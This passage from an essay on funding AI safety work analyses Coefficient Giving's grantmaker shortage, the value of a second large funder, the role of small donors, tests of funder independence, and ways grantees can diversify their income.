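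Scott Alexander, a writer who has evaluated grants for SFF, asked why, if money was plentiful, he could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave four possible reasons:

- The organisation wants other funders, and money from outside Coefficient is scarcer.
- It could use the money well, but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee every few months.
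- It is waiting for Coefficient staff to review it.

A new funder could fill three of these gaps with little original research, because someone has already examined the organisation, but it would need to know which reason applied. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF the reason for each applicant, which would take almost no effort and save evaluators a lot of work.

The shortage is more serious for what Muehlhauser calls active grantmaking, in which staff identify a missing organisation, recruit a founder and help launch it. Coefficient's new hires would spend much of their time on this. Aaron Scher, another commenter, pointed out that the value of more grantmakers depends on how well active grantmaking works, and said he had seen no evidence that would settle that question. If it works poorly, some would-be grantmakers would do more good running projects themselves. A new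 funder should therefore begin with a few experienced people who add to the funding of proven organisations, and take up active grantmaking later.

### What a second large funder changes

Lewars accepts that new foundations might hire people who all think alike. The table shows how much that would matter if either of two equally good funders could pay for a project alone. Good projects are worth +1 and harmful ones −1, as in the earlier model.

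| Funders | Good projects that both miss | Harmful projects that at least one funds |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 16% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.8 | 10% | 22% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 6% | 25% |
| Two, independent errors | 2.5% | 29% |

In each row, wrong rejections fall by as many percentage points as wrong approvals rise. If 10% of applications are harmful, the second funder does more good than harm as long as the harm from a harmful project is less than nine times the benefit from a good one. That limit is the same at every correlation. A second funder with the same outlook as the first is mostly a wasted opportunity, because it corrects few of the first funder's mistakes and adds few of its own.

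Lewars replies that there are talented people outside the usual circles, including many of the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. They would bring experience with budgets, weak organisations and fraud. Few could judge a research plan in AI alignment, so they would need technical colleagues, but a mixed team might well share fewer assumptions with Coefficient than a team of former Coefficient staff would.

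He also concedes that a new funder would probably make worse decisions at first. If its typical error were 40% larger than Coefficient's, and the two funders' errors were independent, only 4% of good projects would go unfunded, but 36% of harmful ones would get money from at least one funder. The second funder would then be worth having only if the harm from a harmful project were less than about 5.4 times the benefit of a good one. Inexperience matters most for dangerous projects, so a new funder should spend its first year or two funding stipends, training and established research groups.

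Duplicated work is a weaker objection. Of $100 million worth of good projects, the first funder would wrongly reject $16 million. An independent second funder would fund about $13 million of that, and one with a correlation of 0.8 with the first would fund about $6 million. If reviewing everything again cost 2% of the amount requested, or $2 million, the second review would be worth its cost in both cases, provided the projects it saved did at least a third more good per dollar than the grants the second funder would otherwise have made. Two funders can also accidentally pay for the same budget, as Lewars notes, but they could avoid most such cases by exchanging lists of pending grants each week.

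The unilateralist's curse remains the best reason for caution about building more large funders. The two funders should agree to require approval from both for any project that could do more than nine times as much harm as a good project does good. If their errors are independent, this rule would fund 71% of good projects and 2.5% of harmful ones. The curse is therefore a stronger reason for large funders to make such an agreement than for having only one large funder.

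### What small donors can add

A donor with $50,000 cannot build a foundation but can give before the new fortunes arrive. One field-builder who works on AI safety communications and policy argues that such donors should give now, make grants directly, and take risks that large funders avoid. Early money can help an organisation start and build a track record, and a large funder can expand it later. On this view, donors who pool their money through an adviser lose most of their advantage, because the adviser averages their different ideas into one strategy.

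For some kinds of giving, the number of donors also matters. The field-builder says each donor can give at most $7,000 directly to a US political campaign, so a hundred donors can give far more than one billionaire. Individuals can also give to lobbying groups if they are willing to forgo a tax deduction.

The field-builder expected Anthropic's stock market debut to take longer than it did. Early donors now have a shorter lead, though many staff must still wait until spring. No data supports the claim that independent donors can have "orders of magnitude" more impact than large grantmakers. The field-builder wants these donors to move fast and back public campaigns by name, but also wants them to have trusted advisers and wants the field to coordinate where their money goes. Advice and coordination matter most for the campaigns, and much less for a researcher's stipend, because a campaign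 that goes badly could discredit later ones.

A small donor can find projects without doing a full investigation. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, a Manifund initiative, ran a $1 million round that drew 581 applications. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 and that 33 received money, an average of about $30,000 each. If all 33 were among the endorsed projects, 58 others had a reviewer's support but no grant. Funding those at the same average would have cost less than $1.8 million.

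### Why outside money might do two to five times as much good

Coefficient claims that outside donors can find AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. This could be true even if Good Ventures chooses its grants well. Its marginal grants are the weakest it makes, and it leaves some stronger projects to others because its owners exclude them or the grantee needs different donors.

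Limits on one donor's share can raise the multiple further. Suppose a group accepts no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and does 2.5 times as much good per dollar as a marginal grant. A new dollar from an outside donor does 2.5 units of good and lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures. That second dollar also does 2.5 units, instead of the 1 it would have done as a marginal grant. The gain of 1.5 brings the outside dollar's total to 4 units. By the same arithmetic, projects only 1.5 to 3 times as good as a marginal grant would produce the whole range of two to five.

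The effect disappears if Good Ventures would not add the matching dollar, or if the group could have raised the outside money anyway. The multiple should also fall as more donors arrive and fund the best of the excluded projects. Coefficient Giving published the multiple in October 2025, well before the Anthropic share sale, so a donor in 2027 should ask for a newer figure.

The claim helps Coefficient recruit donors to its advisory service, which is open to people who give at least $250,000 a year. In October 2026 it announced a new managing director to expand that service. More clients would increase its influence over the field even if it never handled their money. The grantees it recommends would also gain, and the recommendations may be good. A donor can check by asking for last year's full list of recommendations, seeing which projects are still short of money, and paying someone outside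 Coefficient to review ten at random.

Coefficient's two claims are harder to reconcile than they seem. If grantmakers are the bottleneck, a donor who brings only money may add to the backlog. The exceptions are projects that Coefficient has already investigated but Good Ventures will not fund, which need little from an outside donor except money. Otherwise, a donor who relies on Coefficient's advice should also consider paying for a grantmaker, preferably one at another organisation.

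### Testing whether a funder is independent

A new funder may add little independence. A donor can check whether the funder has its own money, staff, advisers and sources of applicants, and whether its past decisions have differed from Coefficient's. The table applies these checks to three funders, using information mostly from Manifund's November profiles.

| | Longview | Astralis | OpenAI Foundation |
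|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Many major donors, some referred by Coefficient | More than a dozen donors, with none dominant | A stake in one AI company |
| Staff | 37 of its own | 12 of its own | Its own, but only three named on AI resilience |
| Advisers | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Applicants | Its own research and occasional open calls | Its own research, mainly in Asia and Europe | No public way to apply for AI safety money |
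| Past decisions | Backed work on digital minds that Good Ventures had excluded | Names some grantees but publishes no totals | No published list of AI resilience grants by November |

The evidence of separate judgement is strongest for Longview, which acted on a subject that Good Ventures had rejected. But it shares some channels with Coefficient, such as BlueDot, which offers to introduce its seed grantees to both funders. Astralis's funding is the most clearly separate, because Astralis refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. Its focus on Asia and Europe should also bring it projects that American funders never see.

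The OpenAI Foundation's money and staff are separate from Coefficient's, but its board closely resembles that of the company it part-owns. The foundation's mistakes may therefore be independent of Coefficient's but still favour OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check whether this is so until the foundation publishes its grants.

The most direct test would be for Coefficient and the new funder to make private yes-or-no decisions on the same fifty proposals before discussing them. In the model above, two funders would disagree on about 13 proposals if their errors were independent, about 10 if the correlation were 0.5, and about 6 if it were 0.8. Fifty proposals would allow only a rough estimate. More disagreement is not always better, because a funder that decided by coin toss would disagree with Coefficient on about 25. Someone should also check three years later which funder had been right about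 the disputed projects.

### What grantees can do

Grantees can reduce their dependence on one funder without waiting for new ones. The simplest rule is to cap the share of the budget that comes from any one source. If the cap is s and other donors give O, the largest funder can give at most O × s/(1 − s). A group that raises $4 million from other donors can therefore have a budget of up to $8 million with a 50% cap, or $20 million with an 80% cap. A young organisation would often do better to start with a high cap and lower it over several years than to turn down money it needs now.

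*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for the research organisation's 2025 commitments: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI says diversified funding helps it stay independent in its research and survive changes in what funders want, but it does not say how much each funder gave. SFF recommended about $0.9 million for FAR.AI in 2025, roughly 3% of the total, and the AI Safety Fund now appears to be winding down. Coefficient may well have supplied most of the money. If one funder gives 80% of a budget and four others give 5% each, the effective number of funders is only 1.5. Grantees that advertise a range of supporters should therefore publish the amounts.

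Matching grants can bring in new donors if the matching money depends on their contributions. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million outright for a prize to encourage safety inspections between AI companies, and up to $5 million more at $1 for every $2 from others. The prize can reach $20 million only if other funders put in $10 million. A research group could ask its largest supporter for similar terms on part of a renewal, with a deadline late enough to find new donors. Making the whole grant conditional would be dangerous, because a group that missed the target would lose both sources.

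Reserves give an organisation time to replace a lost funder, and they last longer if that funder's share was small. A reserve of six months' spending lasts six months if all income stops, seven and a half if 80% stops, and a year if half does. Work on digital minds went eleven months without new funders after Good Ventures ruled it out. To cover a gap that long without cuts, an organisation would need about nine months of reserves if it had lost 80% of its income and five and a half if it had lost half. The reserve should be in cash or safe bonds, since a fall in AI shares could hit several donors together.

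Organisations that judge AI companies have to turn some donors away. METR, for example, cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, according to the field-builder who makes the case for small donors. Refusing that money protects METR's credibility but leaves it with fewer alternative funders. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share of the money in the 2026 list rises from 54% to 62%, and the effective number of funders falls from 3.0 to 2.4.

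Even Coefficient's money raises a conflict-of-interest question for such a group, because Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A spokesperson has said that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Coefficient also says that by default it donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy funding free of a financial interest. An evaluator's donor policy should state whether it covers shareholders, current and former staff, and gifts through donor-advised funds. The evaluator should publish the policy before next spring, when Anthropic's employees can give away most of their shares.
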